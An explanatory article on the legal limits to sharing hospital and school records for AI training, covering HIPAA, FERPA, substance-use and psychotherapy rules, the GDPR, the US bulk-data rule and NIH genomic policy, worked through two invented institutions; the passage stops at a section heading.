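# Legal Limits on Sharing Medical and Educational Records for AI Training

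## What institutions are asked to share and who answers for it

Hospitals, schools and universities keep detailed records, such as clinical notes, scans, test results, essays, marks and recordings of lessons, to treat patients and teach students. Companies and research groups now also ask for these records to train artificial intelligence (AI) models. Lawyers call this a secondary use, meaning a use other than the care or teaching for which the institution made the record.

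Several bodies of law limit secondary use. In the United States, the main federal statutes are HIPAA, which covers health information, and FERPA, which covers student records. The European Union has the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the United Kingdom has its own version. Clinicians also owe their patients a duty of confidence, and contracts with software suppliers may add further limits. Here, "data holder" means the institution that keeps the records, and "developer" means the company or research group that trains the model.

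### What training does with a record

A language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, the developer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words), has the model predict the next token, compares the prediction with the actual token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more probable. This process repeats billions of times. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, often on a smaller set of examples of one task. The finished model contains weights rather than documents, but it can retain particular examples closely enough for someone to extract or detect them later. This memorisation is one reason privacy law matters for AI training.

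A patient's history suits this method because it is already a sequence. Epic Systems, a US company that sells record software to hospitals, used this approach to build a family of models called Comet. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes how they converted the histories of 118 million patients into sequences totalling 115 billion events, each one a diagnosis, a drug order, a laboratory result or the passing of time. Comet predicts the next event. To estimate a patient's risk of a stroke, the program generates many possible futures for that patient and counts the strokes. Over 78 tasks, the models generally matched or beat single-task models, though they fell short on complications among patients treated for high cholesterol. Accuracy rose with the size of the model and the amount of training, and on most tasks it had not levelled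 off, which largely explains why developers keep asking for more records.

Coded events leave out much of what a doctor writes down, so developers want the notes as well. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Lang1, a model trained on 80 billion tokens from the records of NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, mixed with 627 billion tokens of internet text. The team tested it on five predictions, including whether a patient would return within 30 days and whether an insurer would refuse a claim. After the first stage of training, Lang1 did about as well as guessing. It became useful only after the team fine-tuned it on notes labelled with the actual outcomes, which raised its average score to 85.2%, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% means the model ranks every patient who had the outcome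 above every patient who did not. DeepSeek R1, a general model about 670 times larger, scored 72.5% without fine-tuning.

Those competing models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may have narrowed since. A second comparison is more relevant to what hospitals are asked to share. A model of similar size with extra training on published biomedical text trailed Lang1 by 17.9 points when each had only 100 labelled notes to learn from. Published text was a poor substitute for notes. A developer who wants notes also has good reason to want the outcomes. Scans work the same way, with the image as the question and the radiologist's report or the later diagnosis as the answer.

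In education, marks and corrections serve as the outcome. *StudentSim* (2026) describes a model trained on real essays from an online school to imitate individual learners of English. Each example pairs a learner's profile with the essay that person wrote, mistakes included. The profile gives nationality, level, average grade and most common errors; one learner's lists 37 spelling mistakes and 30 badly chosen words. Compiling it requires graded and corrected essays. The profile also describes one person fairly closely, even though it contains no name.

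Recorded lessons are scarce, and role-played lessons are a poor substitute. *TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) reports that a Google team paid contractors to impersonate students and found the results too noisy for training. The paper's own model drew on 100,000 hours of one-to-one tutoring on Polygence, an online tutoring platform. After fine-tuning, students' share of the talking doubled and conversations had 50% more turns. A model played the students in these tests, so the results don't show whether real students would learn more.

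### Two invented requests

The worked examples from here on use two invented institutions, Alder Hospital and Birch School District. Alder has 200,000 patients and 1.5 million clinical notes. An AI company has asked for all the notes, with dates and diagnoses, to fine-tune a model that drafts discharge letters. Birch has 20,000 pupils and 150,000 essays written by pupils on a software supplier's website. A different AI company wants the essays, with marks and teachers' comments, to train a marking program.

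Both collections average seven and a half documents per person, and linked documents narrow down who someone is much faster than a single page does.

### How identifiable the records are

An invented note from Alder reads, "Maria Keller, born 4 May 1961, record 40817, seen 3 March 2025 with chest pain." The law treats the note differently depending on how much of it remains.

| State of the data | What the note might look like | Consequence |
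|---|---|---|
| Identifiable | The note as written | Privacy law applies in full |
| Pseudonymised | "Patient K-2093, born 4 May 1961, seen 3 March 2025 with chest pain"; Alder keeps the list that links K-2093 to Maria Keller | Still personal data under the GDPR in Alder's hands; the full dates also keep it identifiable under HIPAA's usual checklist |
| De-identified (a US term) | "Patient aged 63, seen in 2025 with chest pain" | HIPAA stops applying, if the rest of the file meets its standard |
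| Anonymous (the EU and UK term) | "212 of 1,140 patients in their sixties came with chest pain" | Data-protection law stops applying, if nobody can reasonably trace a person |

Records can qualify as de-identified under HIPAA if a fixed list of details is deleted, but European law treats them as anonymous only if no one can still be identified by any means reasonably likely to be used. A file of individual patient records with the listed details deleted may therefore meet the standard in Ohio but not in Germany. Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, notes in Stanford HAI's *De-Identifying Medical Patient Data Doesn’t Protect Our Privacy* (2021) that researchers have repeatedly re-identified patients by matching de-identified records with voter rolls or newspaper reports of accidents. Once a hospital has de-identified its records, anyone can trade them under HIPAA.

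Deleting names alone achieves little under any of these laws. In November 2026 Weill Cornell Medicine, a New York medical school, announced that individuals had put radiology patients' information into AI tools without permission. *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* (Stempniak, 2026) reports that the material held no names, addresses or telephone numbers, but did include medical record numbers, dates of service and diagnoses. The first two are on HIPAA's list of details to remove. Weill Cornell found no sign of misuse, but it still had to suspend the research, request deletion of the data and publish a notice. It did so in its own name, although individuals had entered the data.

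Free text is harder to de-identify because a name can appear anywhere in it. For *Million Tutoring Moves (MTM)*, Kizilcec, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) built a detector for tutoring transcripts and replaced each name or place it found with a realistic substitute, so that any it missed would blend in. The detector caught 97.7% of the identifying details in 100 test transcripts. If Birch's essays contained two such details each and the detector performed equally well on them, it would miss about 7,000 of the 300,000 details.

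### The legal roles

Under HIPAA, a contractor that handles identifiable patient information for a hospital is a business associate, and the two must sign a business associate agreement that sets out what the contractor may do. A cloud service provider (CSP) that stores only de-identified records is not a business associate, according to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) in *If a CSP receives and maintains only information that has been de-identified*. FERPA binds the school or university, which may let a contractor see students' records on certain conditions and must keep control over how the contractor uses them.

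Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and under its instructions. A party's role depends on what it does, whatever the contract calls it. If Birch were in France and its software supplier stored essays for the district, the supplier would be a processor. If the supplier then used the essays to train its own marking program for its own purposes, it would become a controller for that training and would need a separate legal basis.

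### Three ways data reach a model

In an export, the data holder prepares a dataset and hands over a copy. It decides whether to release anything, in what form and to whom, and it is responsible for the lawfulness of the release. The developer is responsible for what it does with the data afterward, in Europe as a controller if the data are still personal. In the United States, a developer that receives de-identified records may have few obligations beyond the contract, so Alder has the most leverage over the 1.5 million notes before it releases them.

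When an intermediary sells records, it can be unclear who decided to share them. Vee recounts in *Student Data is the New Oil* that in February 2024 a company called Catalyst Research Alliance was offering a "University of Michigan" training dataset of 85 hours of academic speech and 829 student papers for $25,000. The press questioned the university. After 404 Media published *University of Michigan Sells Recordings of Study Groups and Office Hours*, a spokesperson replied that the university had asked the vendor to stop and that the vendor had made no sales. She also told Gizmodo that student volunteers had contributed the material to two research studies decades earlier. Those students could hardly have had language models in mind, and institutions with old research collections should expect to be asked whether contributors agreed to this use.

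**Reuse by a vendor.** A supplier that already holds records to run its product may also train on them, without anyone sending it a dataset. Whether it is allowed to often depends on a clause in the software contract. For US patient data, HHS (2008) advised that removing identifiers is itself a use of the data, so a contractor may do it only as far as its business associate agreement allows. HIPAA then lets the contractor use the de-identified data for any purpose. A de-identification clause that a purchasing department signed years ago could therefore determine whether Alder's notes are used to train a model.

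Hospitals and vendors each try to place responsibility on the other. *AI Contracts in Health Care*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, advises vendors to make their clients promise that they hold every consent the vendor's processing requires. A hospital that does so will find it hard to blame the vendor later. Families may sue the hospital directly in any case. In November 2026, *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) reported a suit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio over Abridge, a tool that records and transcribes consultations. The complaint alleges that recordings went to Abridge's servers, that the company used them to improve its products, and that the hospital never properly obtained parents' consent. The hospital strongly disputes this, and no court had decided the point when the report appeared.

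Vendor reuse can be subject to stricter terms. Epic drew Comet's training data from Cosmos, a pool of de-identified records from 310 health systems. The participants elect a council that governs the pool, and Waxler and colleagues write that only contributing systems may use the data and the tools built on them. Polygence had no school acting as an intermediary between it and its participants. It relied on its own terms of use, let participants opt out and told them at the start of each call that it was recording.

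The firmest contractual answer for schools so far is a ban on training. According to *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026), the National Academy for AI Instruction, a US initiative that trains teachers to use AI, published a binding agreement for suppliers in September 2026, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has joined it. The academy's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) defines training broadly, as any use of data to alter a model's weights or behaviour, and forbids it for pupils' and teachers' data, with one narrow exception for safety and security. The ban also covers de-identified data: "De-identification is not a loophole." But the agreement runs for only two years, a district has to request its terms, and it excludes general-purpose products that schools license but that the supplier did not design mainly for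 education. Birch would benefit only if its essay platform's supplier had signed.

An institution can bring the model to the data, so that the records stay on a system it controls and the training happens there. NYU Langone did this with Lang1, as both data holder and developer. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the computing, 64 specialised chips running for 30 days, would cost about $180,000 at cloud prices. They also plan a service through which outside researchers could submit models for testing without seeing any notes. When an outside company does the training, it works inside a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system from which users cannot remove the records.

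The data holder decides who enters and what leaves, and it answers for both. Trained models are harder to handle than other outputs. If a model's weights have memorised parts of Alder's notes, letting the company take the model away is a kind of export, and Alder has to judge it as one. Owning the model gives the data holder some control over where it goes. When the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft announced a joint medical model in 2026, trained with the clinic's de-identified data, they agreed that the clinic would own it and that Microsoft would offer it to customers through its cloud service. Such partnerships are becoming more common among US teaching hospitals, and Athni (2026), in *Academic Medical Centers Partner with Industry for Co-Development of Clinical AI*, expects this to make ownership, revenue sharing and rules for de-identified data more pressing.

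### The order of questions

The law firm Morgan Lewis advises US health institutions to ask first whether HIPAA applies, then whether the data identify patients, whether the law permits the use, what the contracts allow, which state laws add requirements and who owns the result. Alder and Birch have to answer similar questions, with Europe and schools included. They need to know which laws and promises apply to the records and whether this developer may receive them. They also need to know whether there is a lawful route for sharing identifiable records and, if not, whether they can remove enough identifying information to share without one. They then have to decide whether the developer needs a copy or can train where the records are held, what the contract must forbid and who will check compliance. Last, they have to settle who controls the trained model and what happens to it when the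 agreement ends or a patient or parent objects.

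## Checking which rules follow the records and who may receive them

Medical records about the same student can fall under different laws. A student who sees doctors at both the university's clinic and its hospital will usually have a record covered by FERPA at the clinic and one covered by HIPAA at the hospital. A data holder therefore has to sort its records by law before it answers a request.

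### Health records held by schools and universities

HIPAA's definition of PHI leaves out records that FERPA protects, so it makes sense to check FERPA first. Suppose Birch employs a nurse who keeps a file on each pupil's vaccinations and asthma attacks. Birch receives federal education funds and the file relates directly to pupils, so it is an education record. HHS and the US Department of Education reach the same result in their *Joint Guidance* (2019) when a school bills Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, for a pupil's care, and when an outside contractor runs the health room on the school's behalf.

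A county nurse who vaccinates pupils in the school gym but doesn't act for the school creates no education records. HIPAA applies to her files if her employer bills insurers electronically. FERPA doesn't cover most private schools below university level because they take no money from the Department of Education. HIPAA applies to their doctors' files if the doctors' employer bills insurers electronically.

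At a university clinic, FERPA covers the students' files. If the university bills electronically, HIPAA covers the files of staff and relatives who use the same clinic. FERPA classifies a clinician's notes on an adult or university student as treatment records if they are used only for treatment and open only to those providing it. The notes lose that status once the clinic discloses them to anyone else, including an AI developer. The university then needs the student's written consent or one of FERPA's exceptions to share them.

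A university hospital normally falls under HIPAA because it treats people whether or not they are students. But if it runs the student clinic for the university, FERPA covers the students' clinic files. A university can also declare itself a "hybrid entity", which limits HIPAA to its health-care units. Health information in its research department then falls outside HIPAA, although research rules and consent forms may still protect it.

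### Records with stricter rules

The federal regulations at 42 CFR Part 2 protect records of treatment for drug and alcohol problems. They apply to federally assisted programmes that present themselves as offering such treatment, which in a general hospital usually means a dedicated unit. An emergency doctor's remark that a patient drinks heavily is ordinary PHI, but a note from the addiction unit is a Part 2 record. The law firm Reed Smith points out that Part 2 also applies to the programmes' vendors and other lawful holders of the records, including many organisations already bound by HIPAA.

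Sharing Part 2 records generally requires the patient's written consent. Since HHS revised the rule in 2024, a single consent can cover all future uses for treatment, payment and health-care operations. Health-care operations include producing de-identified data. Part 2 restricts only information that would identify someone as having had a substance-use disorder, so it does not apply to a properly de-identified copy. But the hospital has to use the original records to make that copy, and it should check that the patients' consents allow this.

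A civil enforcement programme under HHS's Office for Civil Rights took effect on 16 February 2026, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). HHS says this is the first time civil enforcement has been available for these records. The office has since begun to accept complaints, investigate possible violations and receive breach reports (Feldesman, *Office for Civil Rights Announces Part 2 Confidentiality Enforcement Program*, 2026).

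HIPAA gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes, which are a mental health professional's notes on a counselling conversation, kept apart from the rest of the record. Diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and treatment plans do not count, even if a psychiatrist wrote them. The hospital needs the patient's signed authorisation for almost any use of the notes. The exception for the hospital's own "training programs" covers training student therapists, not AI models. No exception covers removing identifiers, so it is safest to leave these notes out. If a therapist types the same notes into the main record, they lose the special protection there, and a search for separately stored notes will miss them.

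HIPAA sets a minimum, and stricter state laws apply on top of it. Three states show how much they vary:

- Illinois generally requires a person's written authorisation before anyone releases identifiable results of a genetic test. People can sue under its Genetic Information Privacy Act for $2,500 per negligent violation and $15,000 per intentional or reckless one.
- Texas defines the organisations bound by its medical privacy law broadly enough to include anyone who comes into possession of PHI. An AI company that receives identifiable Texan records therefore has duties under the statute as well as under its contract.
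- California regulates de-identified patient data too. A contract to sell or license such data must ban re-identification and pass the same restrictions on to later recipients, if either party lives or does business in the state.

### Promises and copyright

Promises made when records were collected may also restrict their use. Since 2019, the Common Rule, the US regulation on federally funded research with people, has required researchers who collect identifiable information to state in the consent form either that they may remove identifiers and reuse the information without asking again, or that nobody will reuse it, even with identifiers removed. Data collected under the second statement must stay out of a training set, however well the hospital anonymises them.

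Privacy notices bind hospitals in a similar way, because HIPAA forbids them to use PHI in ways that are inconsistent with their own notices. A hospital may revise its notice, but it can apply the revision to older records only if the earlier notice reserved that right. HHS issued new model notices in February 2026, as Butzel's *HHS-OCR Kicks Off Enforcement Program for Substance Use Disorder Treatment Records* (2026) reports, so many hospitals have had reason to revise theirs. Alder needs to check the old versions of a notice as well as the current one.

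Copyright is separate from privacy, so deleting a name does not affect it. Pupils generally own the copyright in their essays because they are not the school's employees. Teachers are employees, so the district usually owns the copyright in their comments. Birch could therefore be free to license the comments but not the essays they refer to.

Four high-school students sued iParadigms, the company behind the plagiarism checker Turnitin, for storing their essays. In 2009 a US appeals court ruled that the storage was fair use, a defence to copyright infringement, partly because the company used the essays for comparison and not for their expression. That reasoning fits a marking program less well, because the program learns from how pupils write. US courts have not settled when AI training is fair use. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text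 and data mining unless the owner has reserved that right.

Records can also contain licensed material. Essay prompts may come from a publisher's test. Hospital files often contain procedure codes that the American Medical Association owns and licenses, or questions from a commercial memory test. Alder's request covers notes and diagnoses. The US diagnosis codes are free to use, so only test forms and procedure codes copied into the notes need a license check.

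### The US rule on bulk sensitive data

Some limits depend on the recipient. Since 8 April 2025 the US Justice Department has restricted deals that give certain foreign countries access to large amounts of Americans' personal data. On its *Data Security* page, the department calls the rule "effectively" a set of export controls and lists AI development among the uses it fears. Requirements to conduct audits and vet business partners followed in October 2025. The original rule covered six countries: China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. *Act before the notice arrives* (Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz, 2026) listed the same six in August 2026.

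The rule also reaches "covered persons" outside those countries. They include foreign companies in which such countries, or companies or residents from them, hold 50% or more, and foreign employees of covered companies. Citizenship alone does not determine who is covered. In the text of the rule, *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data* (2025), the Department of Justice explains that a Chinese citizen living in the United States counts as a US person. So does a technology company organised only under US law, even if an investor living in Venezuela owns half of it. If the same company is also organised under the law of Luxembourg, it becomes a covered person. A hospital therefore has to ask where the developer is incorporated and who owns it, even if the developer has an address in California.

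The rule applies once a data holder has given one foreign recipient data on enough people within 12 months.

| Data | Rule applies above | Where an institution may hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people | Genetics clinic |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as protein profiles | 1,000 people | Research laboratory |
| Biometric identifiers, such as voice prints | 1,000 people | Exam-monitoring software |
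| Precise location | 1,000 devices | Campus app |
| Health data | 10,000 people | Clinical notes |
| Financial data | 10,000 people | Billing office |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | 100,000 people | Admissions database |

If a dataset contains several types of data, the lowest threshold among those types applies to the whole dataset. Adding the genomes of 150 patients to a file of 9,000 ordinary medical histories would bring the whole file under the rule.

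The rule covers bulk data "regardless of whether the data is anonymized, pseudonymized, de-identified, or encrypted". Georgia Tech warns its researchers that the rules on human research differ on this point. A hospital that de-identifies its records under HIPAA and then assumes it can trade them freely could break this rule by selling them.

Licensing data to a covered person is "data brokerage", which the rule prohibits. For most types of data, the hospital may hire a covered person as a contractor if it follows federal security requirements, commissions a yearly audit and keeps records for ten years. The security requirements aim to keep the contractor from reaching the sensitive data, through measures such as masking and encryption, so they would rarely allow a contractor to train on readable notes. For bulk genomic data, the rule prohibits even hiring a covered person as a contractor.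 The hospital may license data to a foreign company that is not a covered person, as is usually the case for a German company, only if the company promises by contract not to resell the data to the listed countries, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2025).

The rule can also cover trained models. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions* (2025), the US subsidiary of a company based in a listed country trains a chatbot on bulk personal data, and the chatbot can reproduce the data. Healthcare Law Insights' *Department of Justice Bulk Sensitive Personal Data Transfer Rule* (2026) concludes that licensing such a model to a covered person may be a prohibited sale of the data, and advises checking every AI licence.

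The Justice Department's data security rule has exemptions, including some for clinical trials and for seeking drug approval. The University of Washington's *Does Dept. of Justice Data Security Protection Rule Apply?* also lists an exemption for official business of the US government. A violation can cost $377,700 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, and a wilful one can bring up to 20 years in prison. Private plaintiffs cannot sue under the rule, but some have used an alleged breach of it to support claims under the federal wiretapping law. Anderson and colleagues report that on 16 June 2026 a court in Illinois allowed one such case to proceed against the advertising company Index Exchange.

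### Genomic data from the NIH

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, keeps genomic data in repositories that only approved users may access, and only for approved projects. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) extends those limits to generative models trained on the data, treating the models and their weights as derivatives of the data. Approved users may train a model if NIH has approved that use, but they may share it only with approved collaborators and may not keep it after the project closes. They also may not paste the data into public AI tools.

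This is the strictest rule on models in this area, and it applies whether or not a particular model has memorised anything. NIH presented it as interim and asked researchers how to limit leakage without blocking innovation in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025).

In a draft policy published in December, NIH (2025) proposed to require controlled access for many more kinds of data from the research it funds, including personal health data, individual clinical-trial records and images of the head or face. Researchers could share such data openly only with explicit consent and after a review that found very low risk, or where federal law or an international agreement provided for it. Comments closed on 18 March 2026, and NIH has published them in its *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026).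 A hospital with NIH-funded datasets should check whether NIH has issued a final policy before promising the data to anyone.

### Transfers out of the EU and the UK

European law restricts transfers of personal data abroad whatever their volume. If an engineer in California who works for a separate company views records on a hospital's server in Lyon, that counts as a transfer even if no file moves. The simplest legal ground for a transfer under the GDPR is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. The July 2023 decision for the United States covers only companies certified under the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to it in September 2025, and the challenger appealed. The EU's highest court struck down both earlier US arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, so a hospital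 planning a project of several years should have a second ground ready.

The usual ground for the transfer is the European Commission's standard contractual clauses, a fixed set of terms that the recipient signs. The hospital must also assess whether laws in the recipient's country, such as those on government access to data, would undermine the clauses, and add safeguards if they would. Encryption helps little as a safeguard if the recipient has to read the data to train on them. Even with a valid transfer ground, the hospital needs a separate legal basis for sharing the records.

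Under the UK's parallel system, the test since February 2026 has been whether data protection abroad is "not materially lower" than in the UK. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (July 2026) sets expectations for how data holders make genomic data available to approved users.

The GDPR's transfer rules do not cover anonymous data, but the Justice Department's rule does. The GDPR would not stop a French hospital from sending a truly anonymous file on 50,000 patients to a company in Shanghai, whereas the Justice Department's rule would stop Alder from selling the same company such a file.

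### Sorting Alder's 200,000 patients

Suppose Alder finds four special groups among its patients. The table counts each patient once.

| Group | Patients | What applies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction unit | 5,000 | Part 2 | Separate permission |
| Student clinic that Alder runs for a university | 6,000 | FERPA | Separate permission |
| Genetics clinic | 2,000 | State law and the 100-person threshold | Separate permission |
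| Old research study whose consent form ruled out reuse | 3,000 | The promise | Stay out |
| Everyone else | 184,000 | HIPAA | Go forward |

The last group has 1.38 million notes, at seven and a half per patient. Alder also removes 20,000 psychotherapy notes that belong to 4,000 of these patients, but keeps their other notes. That leaves 1.36 million notes, about 91% of what the company asked for. Before sharing them, Alder still has to find a lawful route or remove identifiers. It excludes all genomic files that its researchers obtained from NIH.

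Sorting notes by department will miss text that doctors copied from the addiction unit into other departments' notes. If one in a thousand of those notes contained such text, sorting would miss 1,360 of them. Alder can search for the unit's name, its clinicians and drugs such as methadone, then have someone read a sample of the notes the search did not find.

The company's ownership could still stop the whole transfer. If the company is American, the Justice Department's rule does not block the sale. If it is German, Alder needs the promise against onward sale. If it is incorporated in Shanghai, Alder could license it ordinary health data on no more than 10,000 patients in any 12 months. Alder should also ask a US company where it plans to sell the discharge-letter model, because licensing the model in the listed countries may be unlawful if it can reproduce the notes.

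## Using identifiable medical records in the United States

Under HIPAA, a hospital may not use or disclose PHI unless the Privacy Rule, which governs who may see health information, permits or requires it. HHS issued the rule in December 2000 and modified it in August 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026). None of the rule's permissions mentions training an AI model, so Alder has to fit its 1.36 million remaining notes under a permission that HHS wrote for other activities.

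Four permissions can cover AI training on identifiable medical records. They apply to the hospital's own operations, uses with a patient's signed authorisation, research under a waiver, and limited data sets. Section numbers below refer to Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

### The hospital's own operations

Section 164.506 lets a hospital use protected health information for treatment, payment and health-care operations without asking patients. Treatment means the care of particular patients, so it covers running a finished model on a patient's scan but hardly covers training one on other patients' scans. Morgan Lewis gives examples of AI work that may qualify, such as a first reading of X-rays (treatment), checking bills (payment) and looking for trends in large datasets (operations). These examples involve using an AI tool, whereas a hospital that wants to build one usually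 has to rely on the operations category.

Section 164.501 lists the activities that count as health care operations. Quality assessment and improvement best fits AI training, provided that the primary purpose of any resulting study is not generalisable knowledge, meaning findings intended to hold beyond the institution. A hospital that trains a model to catch infections earlier on its own wards meets this condition. If its main aim is to show other hospitals how to catch infections, it is doing research and needs a different permission.

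Publishing a project's results does not by itself determine whether it counts as health care operations or research. When HHS issued the rule, it accepted that a project could begin as operations and later produce findings worth publishing, and it advised hospitals to document the change. Problems usually arise when a hospital classifies a project as quality improvement after promising a funder or a company something broader.

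The operations must normally be the hospital's own. Under section 164.506(c)(4), Alder may disclose PHI for another hospital's quality improvement only if both hospitals have or had a relationship with the patient and the information concerns that relationship. Ten hospitals therefore cannot simply exchange all their records to build a shared model.

### How much of the record

Even when HIPAA permits a use or disclosure, a hospital must make reasonable efforts to limit PHI to the minimum necessary for the purpose (sections 164.502(b) and 164.514(d)). It may not use a whole medical record unless it can specifically justify doing so. The limit applies to health care operations, research under a waiver and limited data sets, but not to disclosures to a clinician for treatment or to uses and disclosures the patient has authorised.

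This limit ties necessity to a purpose, so it helps to set a target before training. Otherwise, because models such as Epic's Comet tend to improve with more data, a developer could call any quantity necessary. Alder could train a model on records from 10,000 patients, then 20,000, then 40,000, and stop when the model reaches the accuracy that the hospital's doctors asked for. HIPAA does not require this method, but using it would give Alder a written reason for the amount of data it used.

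### What a contractor may do

A business associate may use PHI only as its contract permits or the law requires. Under section 164.504(e), the contract generally cannot let the business associate do anything with PHI that would violate the Privacy Rule if the hospital did it. Alder may hire a company to train a model for Alder's wards, because Alder could do that work itself.

The same section also lets a contractor use PHI for its own "proper management and administration". The contractor may combine the records of several client hospitals, which HIPAA calls data aggregation, for analyses that relate to those hospitals' operations. Ten hospitals that cannot exchange records directly may be able to have a common contractor combine them for such analyses.

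Software contracts often let the vendor use customers' data for "product improvement". HIPAA has no such category, and lawyers can interpret the rule as either allowing or forbidding AI training.

On the broad reading, training is part of the service. A vendor that corrects its model by studying its transcription errors gives each hospital better transcription, which helps the hospital's quality improvement. Data aggregation lets the vendor learn from all its customers' errors together. The work also counts as managing the vendor's business, because every software company has to maintain its products. Other customers benefit too, but the vendor has already seen the records lawfully, and forbidding it to learn from its mistakes would leave patients with a worse tool.

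On the narrow reading, the rule's definition covers quality improvement by the hospital, and data aggregation must serve the hospitals whose records the vendor combines. A model that the vendor sells to a hospital outside that group, or to an insurer, serves the vendor's business. Under this reading, "management and administration" means tasks such as keeping accounts and taking legal advice. If it included product development, the limits on contractors would mean little, because a vendor could describe almost any profitable use that way.

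Morgan Lewis takes the narrow view that a hospital cannot use PHI to train a general-purpose model, even if it first used the data for a permitted purpose. For other models, Morgan Lewis's *Healthcare AI Deployment* (2026) advises hospitals to avoid or limit training on PHI unless the model stays in a closed environment developed by or for the hospital. Even then, the hospital should first check which HIPAA permission applies and what will happen to the data afterwards.

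The narrow reading fits the text better when a vendor ships the trained model to customers that contributed no records, but the broad reading is more persuasive when only the contributing hospitals use the model. HHS has offered little help, and its index of privacy guidance, last reviewed on 7 April 2026, lists nothing on AI. The lawsuits over recorded consultations may bring the question before a court. A hospital cannot solve the problem by signing the vendor's clause, because a contract cannot permit a use that HIPAA forbids.

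### Authorisation from patients

Section 164.508 lets a hospital disclose PHI for almost any purpose the patient has authorised in writing. The form must describe the information, identify who may disclose and receive it, state each purpose, give an expiry date or event, and be signed and dated. It must also explain that the patient can revoke it, that the recipient might pass the information on outside HIPAA's protection, and whether treatment depends on signing. Outside research trials, a hospital usually may not require a patient to sign as a condition of treatment.

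A research authorization form may state that it has no expiry date. Since 2013 it may also cover future studies, if it describes them well enough for a patient to expect them. The general consent form that patients sign at admission rarely meets these requirements, and the law firm Morgan Lewis warns hospitals not to confuse it with a research authorization.

Authorisation is the clearest way for a company to train a commercial product on PHI, because the company does not have to argue that the training counts as health care operations or research. But the wording of the authorisation is often too vague, since a patient who agrees to "service improvement" may not realise that a company will train a model. It is also often hard to get enough authorisations, because many former patients will have moved or died and others will ignore the letter. If older or sicker patients answer less often,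 the model will learn less about them.

Patients can also obtain their own records and give them to a developer. A new Privacy Rule that HHS published in November 2026 cuts hospitals' deadline for answering patients' requests from 30 days to 15, with one possible extension (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). Hospitals must comply with the new deadlines by July 2027. Access through a portal or an app will be free (Gayed, 2026, *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*). HIPAA generally stops protecting the copy once it reaches an app that neither a hospital nor its contractor runs. The app's terms, along with consumer and state privacy laws, then determine whether its owner may train on the records.

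### Research with a waiver

Section 164.512(i) lets researchers use PHI without patients' authorisation if an independent board waives that requirement. The board may be an institutional review board (IRB), which reviews the ethics of research with people, or a privacy board, which considers only privacy. A privacy board must include at least one member with no ties to the hospital or the researchers.

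The board must find that the study poses no more than a minimal risk to privacy. This requires an adequate plan to protect identifiers, a plan to destroy them as early as the research allows, and written assurances that nobody will reuse the PHI or disclose it further, with a few exceptions such as official oversight. The board must also find that the researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver or without PHI.

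Companies can apply for the waiver too, because HIPAA defines research by its aim of contributing to generalisable knowledge and does not exclude commercial work. A company has a reasonable case if it plans to publish its methods and results, but a weak one if it plans to keep both secret. It must also explain why it needs identifiable notes, because the board cannot properly grant the waiver if de-identified notes would serve as well. Many commercial requests should fail on this requirement.

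Academic researchers can usually explain why they need PHI, especially when they have to link records from several sources. They have more difficulty giving the assurance against reuse, because sending a model's weights to another laboratory may disclose any PHI the model has memorised. Deleting the source files does not remove that risk, so the board should ask where the model will go.

A hospital that discloses records under a waiver must be able to account for the disclosure if the patient asks within six years (section 164.528). If it disclosed the records of 50 or more people for one study, it may instead list the studies to which the patient's record might have gone. Disclosures under an authorisation or in a limited data set are exempt from this accounting.

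Two narrower research permissions are of little use for training. Researchers may look through PHI to prepare a study, but they may not remove any of it, and preparing a study does not include training its model. They also do not need an authorisation or a waiver to study the records of people who have died, if they state that they need the PHI and will use it only for research on the dead. HIPAA protects such records for 50 years after death. Training data drawn only from patients who died would give a badly skewed picture of illness.

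### The Common Rule

The Common Rule's requirements for federally funded research apply alongside HIPAA, and some universities apply them to all their research. Both rules define research by its aim of producing generalisable knowledge, so calling a project "quality improvement" can take it outside both sets of research requirements. That is a good reason to have someone outside the project team check the label.

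The Common Rule covers only living people. Like HIPAA, it lets an IRB waive consent if the risk is minimal and the study would not be practicable otherwise. The IRB must also find that the waiver will not harm participants' rights and welfare. If patients refused a hospital's request for broad consent to future research, an IRB cannot waive consent for them. The same IRB can consider the HIPAA and Common Rule waivers together, and a study that asks patients for permission can put both permissions on one form.

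Section 46.104(d)(4) exempts some research on existing health records from the Common Rule because HIPAA already regulates how the investigator uses them. The exemption suits a study that a hospital's own staff carry out inside the hospital, but not one by a university department outside HIPAA that receives identifiable records, because HIPAA no longer regulates what the department does with them. Researchers who use the exemption still need an authorisation, a waiver or another HIPAA permission.

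The Common Rule may not apply to a company that trains a model with private money. The hospital that supplies the PHI still has to comply with HIPAA, but a privacy board will not consider ethical questions other than privacy.

### The limited data set

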